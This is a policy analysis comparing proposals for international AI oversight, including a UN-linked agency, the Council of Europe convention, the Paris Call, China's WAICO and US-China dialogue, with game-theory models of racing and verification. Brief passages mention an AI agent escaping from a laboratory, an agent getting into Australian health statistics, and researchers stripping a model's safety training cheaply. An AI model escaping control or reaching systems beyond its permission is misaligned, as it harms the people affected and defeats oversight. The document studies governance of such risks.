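Anyone designing a complete system has to decide which functions to combine. For example, the body that pays for a country's AI regulator could also audit it, or governments could give the two jobs to different organisations. Combining functions saves staff and lets inspectors learn from incident reports. But officials may be less open about their mistakes with an organisation that can cut off their country's supply of chips, much as American pilots may find it easier to report theirs to NASA than to the aviation regulator.

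### Two classifications of the proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped eight functions into four model institutions, whose roles new or existing organisations could fill. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The same year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed other people's proposals and sorted them into seven models.

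| Seven models (Maas and Villalobos) | Nearest of the four models (Ho and colleagues) | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC |
| Political consensus and norms | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part | UN climate conferences |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | IAEA |
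| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | The IAEA's emergency centre |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

The UN's Scientific Panel, which governments have since created, is close to the Commission on Frontier AI. Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, co-chairs the Panel. Ho and colleagues warned that politics would be a problem for such a body, and the United States later voted against the Panel's members. Ho and colleagues also feared that an AI Safety Project would struggle to get access to developers' models and would draw safety researchers away from the companies. National institutes have obtained access by agreement, though sometimes for only a few days. Emergency response is the only model in the longer list with no counterpart in the shorter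 one, and no international body has taken it on.

### A single agency linked to the UN

The most familiar centralised design is an agency with its own treaty, open to every state. All members would meet in a general conference, and a smaller board would take most decisions, as at the IAEA. The agency's staff would set safety standards, test models, inspect data centres and help poorer countries, and the board would report violations to the UN Security Council. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI in May 2023. Guterres said a month later that he favoured the idea, but his Advisory Body did not recommend it.

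Gomes argues for an agency that would work like the IAEA without trying to keep models scarce. If governments only restrict access, he expects users to move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models on their own computers, where supervision is weakest. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He would let people share models but build checks into the chips that run them. The plan's weakness is that these chip features are years away, and people could keep using older chips without them.

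Other proposals would give an international authority much more control. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would have to refrain from helping others to build it, and to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop it anywhere. The draft cites an international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early. But armies gave up little by renouncing those lasers, whereas companies and governments expect enormous gains from advanced AI.

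The World Internet Conference group proposes a framework centred on the UN, though this need not mean a single agency. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and from universities in China and abroad. The group regards fragmentation as a growing obstacle to cooperation and wants governments to agree on common standards as early as possible. It describes the UN's existing resolutions, panels and agencies as a framework already under construction. It also counts the World AI Cooperation Organization, then only a Chinese proposal, as a contribution to global governance, so its UN-centred system would have room for organisations that the UN does not run.

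### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments that cannot yet agree on inspections could sign a treaty of general duties and negotiate the details later. The treaty would give them a place to negotiate, but they could still fail to agree. This approach worked well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but governments agreed on limits two and a half years later in the Montreal Protocol. The record on climate is much worse. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

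Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, cites it among several complete designs and recommends its own "conditional AI safety treaty".

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, describes its AI convention as the first binding international treaty of its kind. Countries outside Europe can join. Members must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks and give people a way to complain. They report on their progress to a conference of all members. The convention does not cover national defence, and members may leave out activities that protect national security.

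The convention also lets each member apply its duties to companies directly or deal with companies in some other way, as long as the member declares which. The EU made its declaration when it ratified, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This choice helps governments with different legal systems to join, but the same developer may have different duties in two member countries.

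The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories by June 2026. According to the Council of Europe, they include all the G7 countries, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it in May 2026, 20 months after it opened, and was still the only signatory to have done so that summer. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. If governments are this slow with a treaty that has no inspectors or fines, a stricter one could take much longer.

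### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His request most resembles a framework convention, because he asked for common rules and does not appear to have proposed a new agency to apply them. Independent oversight would go further than the Council of Europe's treaty, whose members report on themselves. But governments could adopt the framework as a General Assembly resolution, which would be weaker because it would not bind anyone.

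A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but it can be done. Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but they had just lived through a disaster, and the convention required them only to share information. Most of the work would fall to Guterres's successor. The Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact that autumn would be obvious occasions to discuss a draft.

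### A coalition of willing states and companies

A smaller group can move without waiting for the rest. France organised the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published on 9 November. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the signatories were:

- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
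- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four non-profit organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* includes companies because, according to the Government of the Netherlands' page on it (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Others can still sign it.

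AI companies that signed Macron's Paris Call promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

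Only two of the ten companies, Cohere and Mistral, are based in a country that signed. This makes the Call useful in one way, because OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not asked them to make. But if OpenAI broke its promise, none of the six governments could act as its home regulator. The three EU members could rely on the AI Act, which predates the Call.

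SCSP, an American think tank, proposed a similar forum with a clearer route into law. Officials, companies, academics and civil society would agree on common standards, which each national regulator would then adopt independently. SCSP ruled out a treaty organisation because ratification is difficult and many people distrust international institutions.

A small club can become influential, as FATF did. But FATF's members could make banking harder for outsiders, and the six governments in Paris control nothing that other countries need as badly as access to banking.

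### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose to create a new intergovernmental organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

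Eight more countries soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. Of the 37, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 contain nearly half the world's people, but their populations add up to about 40 per cent, with more than two-fifths of that in China.

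According to Magliveras (2026), the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development and help members align their rules and technical standards. A Council of all the members will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. None of the functions he lists involves testing models, inspecting data centres or punishing anyone.

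The Council will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to be there, and if they all voted, 18 could carry a decision. No single country could block a vote. China has more formal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched in 2016, because it holds over a quarter of the votes there, enough to stop the most important decisions. In WAICO its influence will depend more on hosting the headquarters, paying for projects and supplying technology.

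WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and a further one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. The members who benefit from a donation will help decide whether to accept it, which weakens this safeguard.

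WAICO's main attraction is probably access to technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download and modify, just before WAICO's launch. It argues that China's efforts to lead on governance would have little success without such models. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the organisation's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. This may depend on whether members have their own engineers, since a country that cannot test a proposed standard has little basis for objecting to it.

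WAICO's treaty is not yet in force. *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (Brasil de Fato, 2026) reported that China became the first country to ratify it in November 2026, and *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 38 founding members. Only three ratifications are needed, so WAICO could start soon, but with very few full members. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if that number did not then rise substantially.

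### Four institutions that start from domestic regulation

Belfield would begin with national laws and add international institutions as governments learned what worked. His 2024 plan has four parts:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Developers tell their government about large training runs in advance. Over time they also have to submit risk assessments, tighten security, report how data centres are used and pass independent tests before release.
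2. **An International AI Agency.** It grows out of the network of national institutes, starting with joint tests and moving on to monitoring national rules and trial inspections. It also shares the benefits of AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only countries whose regulation the agency has certified can import the most advanced chips.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and companies carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites. A pilot comes first, other projects are folded in later, and agreements with adversaries come last.

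The plan gives each participant a reason to comply. A developer needs chips, its government needs permission to import them, and the permission depends on good regulation. It also works without the UN Security Council. But the United States would control much of the chip supply, so it could hold a veto in place of the Council's five permanent members.

Events have weakened the first part. Four months after Belfield wrote, the United States revoked the reporting requirement he wanted to build on, and access to American models for testing is now formally voluntary. He also assumed that progress would keep requiring ever more computing power, with training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030. He acknowledged that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers found significantly more efficient methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations,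 which suggests that his assumption about computing power is a serious problem for the plan.

The order of steps in the fourth part is also risky. If the United States and its allies pooled their resources before talking to China, China might see the project as an attempt to win the race and respond by speeding up its own work.

### Martin and Kelly's model of mutual restraint

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly's two-part article from November 2026 starts with the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

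The first claim depends on how likely a government thinks racing is to cause a catastrophe, as an example that is not from the paper shows. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and a catastrophe at −100. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance that racing causes a catastrophe. That is less than 6 once *p* is above about 3.6 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent should therefore hold back too, while one that puts it at 1 per cent should race.

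Even the cautious government has to know that its rival is holding back. If the rival races anyway, the danger exists whatever the cautious government does, and that government may only lose by holding back. Verification then matters more than promises or penalties, because both governments would want to keep the agreement as long as each could see the other keeping it, so the model depends on methods for checking data centres. Few of those methods are ready.

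### A regime complex in which the UN coordinates

The last design spreads oversight across many institutions. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment described a regime complex for AI in 2024, and the UN's Advisory Body took a similar view that year. The Scientific Panel would assess the evidence, national institutes would test models, and smaller groups of countries would agree on rules among themselves. The UN would bring these bodies together, look for gaps and help countries outside those groups, but it could not overrule any of them.

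This is close to what exists already. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding. Countries can also belong to several parts of it. Georgia, for example, has signed the Council of Europe's convention and joined WAICO. Belonging to both is manageable while neither imposes detailed rules, but would become awkward if they set conflicting standards for the same product.

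The table shows who would do the main jobs in six of these designs.

| Design | Assesses | Tests | Inspects | Audits regulators | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-linked agency | The agency or the Scientific Panel | The agency, with national institutes | The agency | The agency | States, after a report to the Security Council |
| Council of Europe convention | No dedicated body | National authorities | Nobody, without a later protocol | Members discuss each other's reports | National regulators and courts |
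| Paris Call | No dedicated body | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| WAICO | No dedicated body | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Belfield's four institutions | The International AI Safety Report | National institutes, then the agency | National regulators, then the agency | The agency | Countries that export chips |
| Regime complex | The Scientific Panel | National institutes | Only where states agree to it | Voluntary reviews | National governments |

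The designs that cover the most jobs exist only as proposals. The Paris Call and WAICO, which governments created in 2026, leave most of those jobs undone.

### Speed, expertise, legitimacy and vetoes

Small groups are faster partly because fewer members can object. Suppose a text needs everyone's agreement and each government independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking it. Six governments would all agree 89 per cent of the time, 38 governments 46 per cent and 193 governments only 2 per cent. Real governments act in blocs and bargain over the wording, so a UN text has a better chance than 2 per cent, but governments often reach agreement by removing whatever any of them dislikes.

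An organisation can also be founded long before it gains its main powers. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year because its members accepted few obligations. The IAEA's statute came into force in 1957, but the agency did not begin inspecting all the nuclear material in a country until the 1970s. An AI agency that took 15 years to get its main powers would be far too late to oversee the models that governments are worried about now.

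The Paris Call has the best access to expertise, since several leading developers signed it, but those companies would be judging their own conduct. A regime complex can use the national institutes as they are, while a new agency would have to recruit from them. WAICO's expertise would come largely from China.

Legitimacy is the strongest argument for the UN. The six governments that signed the Paris Call make up 3 per cent of UN members, and WAICO's 38 make up about 20 per cent. Belfield's plan would impose conditions on countries that had no part in writing them. The UN is also the only one of these settings in which the United States and China are both full members. But equal votes for governments do not guarantee their citizens a voice, and some governments voting on surveillance or censorship would be protecting their own practices.

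The designs differ in where a single country can block a decision. If an AI agency's board could find a violation by majority vote, as the IAEA's can, a powerful country could veto sanctions but not the finding. WAICO's two-thirds rule also keeps any one country from vetoing its decisions. Under a framework convention, any government can escape a new protocol by refusing to ratify it, but it can't stop the others from going ahead.

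### Centralising or accepting fragmentation

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice for AI in 2020, using the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. They argued that a central body has more political weight, can resolve conflicts between rules, and is cheaper for small countries, which can follow one set of meetings instead of ten. But central bodies are slow to create and hard to reform, and demanding rules may keep out the countries that matter most. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

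Fragmentation also lets powerful countries choose the forum that suits them. In the 1980s rich countries could not get stronger patent rules through the UN's intellectual property agency, so they moved the subject to trade talks. Poorer countries then had to accept the rules as part of a larger package. An AI developer's home government could similarly support whichever body required the least of the company.

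But a second forum can succeed when the first is stuck. The chemicals that replaced CFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The climate treaties already covered these gases, but in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them under the Montreal Protocol, which had working committees and a fund. That agreement would probably have taken longer if only the climate talks could make decisions on greenhouse gases.

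Some oversight does not need to be international. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* examines nine policy areas for four reasons to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to escape rules, countries' unequal capacity to regulate, and a need for systems or rules to work together. It finds a strong case for international cooperation on companies that provide computing power. A customer refused by one country's provider can go to another's, and the resulting harm may reach a third country that cannot regulate either provider.

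The same reasoning supports different designs for other functions. Incident reports are much less useful if one body calls an event a serious incident and another ignores it, so a common definition and a single place to send warnings would help. Testing gains less from a single body, because separate laboratories can catch each other's mistakes if they share their records, as the British, American and Singaporean institutes did.

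## What the United States, China and other governments accept

Nearly every government accepts international discussion of AI and shared evidence about it. But neither the United States nor China has agreed to let an international body check what AI developers do.

### The United States

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, a non-binding call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that passed without a vote in March 2024. Four months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

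American policy changed after President Trump took office in January 2025. The next month, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would not let any international organisation take "centralized control" of AI. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing that summit's voluntary declaration.

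The US government let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue but later voted against the Panel's members. This suggests that it will tolerate a UN forum on AI but objects to a UN body that states its own views on the subject. In September 2025, Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and hoped that the UN would help, so his government does not object to all international verification. He has not proposed anything similar for verifying AI.

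The Trump administration prefers coalitions it leads. The State Department launched one such coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

Pax Silica sets no safety rules for AI models. But its members make many of the parts and materials that chip factories need, so they could in theory supply chips only to countries that regulate AI well. China would have good reason to see this condition as a way of holding it back, because the coalition exists largely to reduce dependence on China.

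### China

China has consistently asked for the UN to lead. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The initiative also stressed national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building had more than 140 co-sponsors, and China voted for the Scientific Panel's members.

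This support has required little of China so far, because neither UN body can inspect a data centre or test a model. A forum where each state has one vote also suits China, which has close ties to much of the developing world. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. This is compatible with its support for the UN, since the new organisation pledges to follow the UN Charter, but it lets China set up projects without American money or consent. Letting foreign experts examine a Chinese developer's training records would be stronger evidence that China supports UN oversight.

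### The European Union, developing countries and Russia

The **European Union** accepts more binding rules than either the United States or China, mostly because it already has the AI Act and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention. European governments would like other countries to adopt similar rules, which would keep European companies from being at a disadvantage. They are also under pressure to loosen their own rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, where its 27 members vote separately.

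**Developing countries** negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, which has 134 members. Two-thirds of the Assembly is 129 votes, so the group could pass any resolution on AI if all its members voted together. Its votes can create a fund or a panel but not force anyone to supply chips. Developing countries generally want the UN to be the main forum, more help acquiring technology, and fewer restrictions on trading it. They are less united on which countries to work with. India joined Pax Silica, Brazil and South Africa joined China's organisation, and Paraguay was the only country to vote with the United States against the Scientific Panel's members.

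**Russia** objects to anything that might limit its sovereignty. When the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as part of a wider pact, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. That December, only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on military AI. Russia did vote for the Scientific Panel's members and has joined China's organisation. Its influence over AI comes more from its Security Council veto than from its own models.

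### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never met for a second round under President Biden. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China discussed AI again before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China described the exchanges as candid and constructive in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

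The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported three points on AI:

- a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with its next meeting by November
- a channel between the two governments for AI incidents
- an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term

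China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

Berkowitz noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what they would tell each other. Without rules on this, an official who learns that an AI agent has escaped from an American laboratory has to decide whether telling China would prevent a crisis or reveal a weakness. A few fixed questions and a deadline, like those in the health regulations, would make that decision easier.

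A channel also works only if somebody answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular tests of the channel with invented incidents would be an easy way to start.

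### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

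Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is uncertain because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of launching a "major military operation", which would leave out most uses of AI in war.

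The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It did not mention an agreement on military decisions.

Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by 5 December. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange, or they may have missed the date. The two governments have not published a list of incidents to report or a common testing method. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion on 23 November of how they were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. The US and Chinese leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in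 mid-December.

The dispute over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders did not resolve the dispute. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relations.

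### Why each country might race even if both prefer restraint

A simple game shows why a dialogue may not be enough. Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back on the most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The invented scores below rate how good each outcome is for each country, with country A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
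| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries would rather both hold back, which is worth 3 to each, than both race, which is worth 1 to each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A promise to hold back does not change this if neither country can tell whether the other is keeping it.

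Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret race early. If they do, the other country starts racing too, and both end up with 1. If the chance is 50 per cent, a country that cheats gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. In this game, a country whose rival holds back does worse on average by cheating once the chance of detection is above one in three.

Restraint is risky even with monitoring, because a country that holds back gains nothing if its rival cheats and the inspectors miss the cheating. The country therefore needs some confidence in its rival, but better monitoring reduces how much it needs.

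| Chance of catching a secret race in time | How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 6% |

The channel agreed in September does little to raise these odds of detection, because it carries only what the sender chooses to report. It could still stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Power meters and inspections would do more to detect cheating, but most of the technology they need is unfinished.

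The game is misleading partly because it assumes that the countries are evenly matched, when the United States has far more computing power. If its leaders expected to win a race, they might score it above 3, and no amount of monitoring would then persuade them to hold back. But if they thought a race was likely to end in catastrophe, they might hold back even without proof that China was doing so.

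The countries also choose only once in the game. Real governments can start with small limits and extend them if the other side complies, which makes cooperation easier. But inspectors can raise false alarms, and a false alarm could start the race that inspections were meant to prevent. The game also has only two players, whereas in reality several companies compete inside each country and would keep competing even if Trump and Xi trusted each other completely.

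### What AI companies have asked for

Leading developers have asked governments for some international oversight, but they disagree about how much. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the Security Council for rapid incident reporting, and Anthropic suggested a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The same month, the head of Meta rejected calls to slow AI development, according to a headline in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas.

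The AI companies' requests to the US government show their interests more clearly. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI wanted federal protection from state AI laws, while Anthropic wanted stricter controls on chip exports and more government testing. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has campaigned against export limits. Anthropic may be right about the security risk, but stricter limits would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

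AI companies have regularly taken part in UN work. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the Secretary-General's Advisory Body, whose members included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke at the second. Employees of large technology firms now sit on the Scientific Panel and the AI for Good commission. This work has not given the UN a right to examine a model. A developer could show that it would accept more oversight by giving a few Panel members access to a model, although the Panel would first need a mandate to use that access.

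### The next Secretary-General

António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council recommends a successor, and the General Assembly then appoints that person. A candidate needs at least nine votes of encouragement in the Council and no vote of discouragement from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 6th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

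The Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without a winner. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported the results for four of the eight candidates.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
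| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, but each still faced at least one possible veto. The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats think a senior UN official could act as caretaker while the search continues, perhaps with new candidates.

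Ivonne A-Baki, the candidate who compared AI to nuclear weapons, is an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated. She made the comparison in a September interview, published as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). According to the fuller account in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she called for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons and said the United States and China had to reach an agreement. She proposed no specific treaty, agency or inspections.

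That leaves much undecided, because nuclear rules treat countries very differently. If AI rules followed the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China could keep their most dangerous systems while other countries promised not to build any. A-Baki presented her friendship with Trump as an advantage, and it might help her bring the American and Chinese governments together. She was still a candidate in October, but diplomats are concentrating on two others.

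Hickok and colleagues call the choice of Secretary-General critical for AI governance. The choice matters mostly through its effect on the UN's agenda and appointments. The next Secretary-General can decide how hard to push for the framework that Guterres wants within a year, and for his proposed Global Fund. If the General Assembly keeps the present procedure, they will also propose the Scientific Panel's next 40 members when the current terms end in February 2029. A caretaker could keep the existing work going but would have less authority to start negotiations.

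The candidates' backgrounds suggest their priorities. Grynspan runs the UN's trade and development agency, which in 2025 proposed shared computing facilities and public disclosure by AI companies. Grossi runs the IAEA and knows more than the other candidates about how inspections fail. But no candidate can win if the United States or China objects, so it would be unwise to campaign on inspecting their data centres.

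### Whether the two largest powers should agree first

The case for starting with an agreement between the United States and China is that a global treaty without them would miss most frontier AI development. Two governments can also negotiate faster than the UN's 193 members, and can share information with each other that neither would give to a larger group.

Two past cases suggest that an understanding between two major powers can make a wider agreement easier and still leave other governments a chance to change it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries then got them to add a duty to negotiate on disarmament and a stronger promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced climate targets, which helped governments reach the Paris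 Agreement a year later.

A bilateral agreement on AI would leave out 191 UN members, many of which are already affected by American and Chinese models. A private channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into its health statistics. The two powers might also agree to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, or write rules that protect their own lead. They also cannot control all the relevant computing by themselves, as the American restrictions on overseas data centres show.

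Bilateral agreements can also collapse quickly. The Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue under the next American president, and the new dialogue depends heavily on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. Xinhua reported that Guterres wants all countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems. A wider group could preserve those baselines if the two leaders fell out, though it could not make either of them comply.

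Which governments act first should depend on the task. Limits on the largest training runs have to begin with the United States and China, because neither will accept limits alone and no one else can impose them. Other governments can start exchanging incident reports without waiting for either country. If the United States and China agree on which incidents to report to each other, they could publish that definition without revealing any secrets, and other countries could use it for their own warnings.
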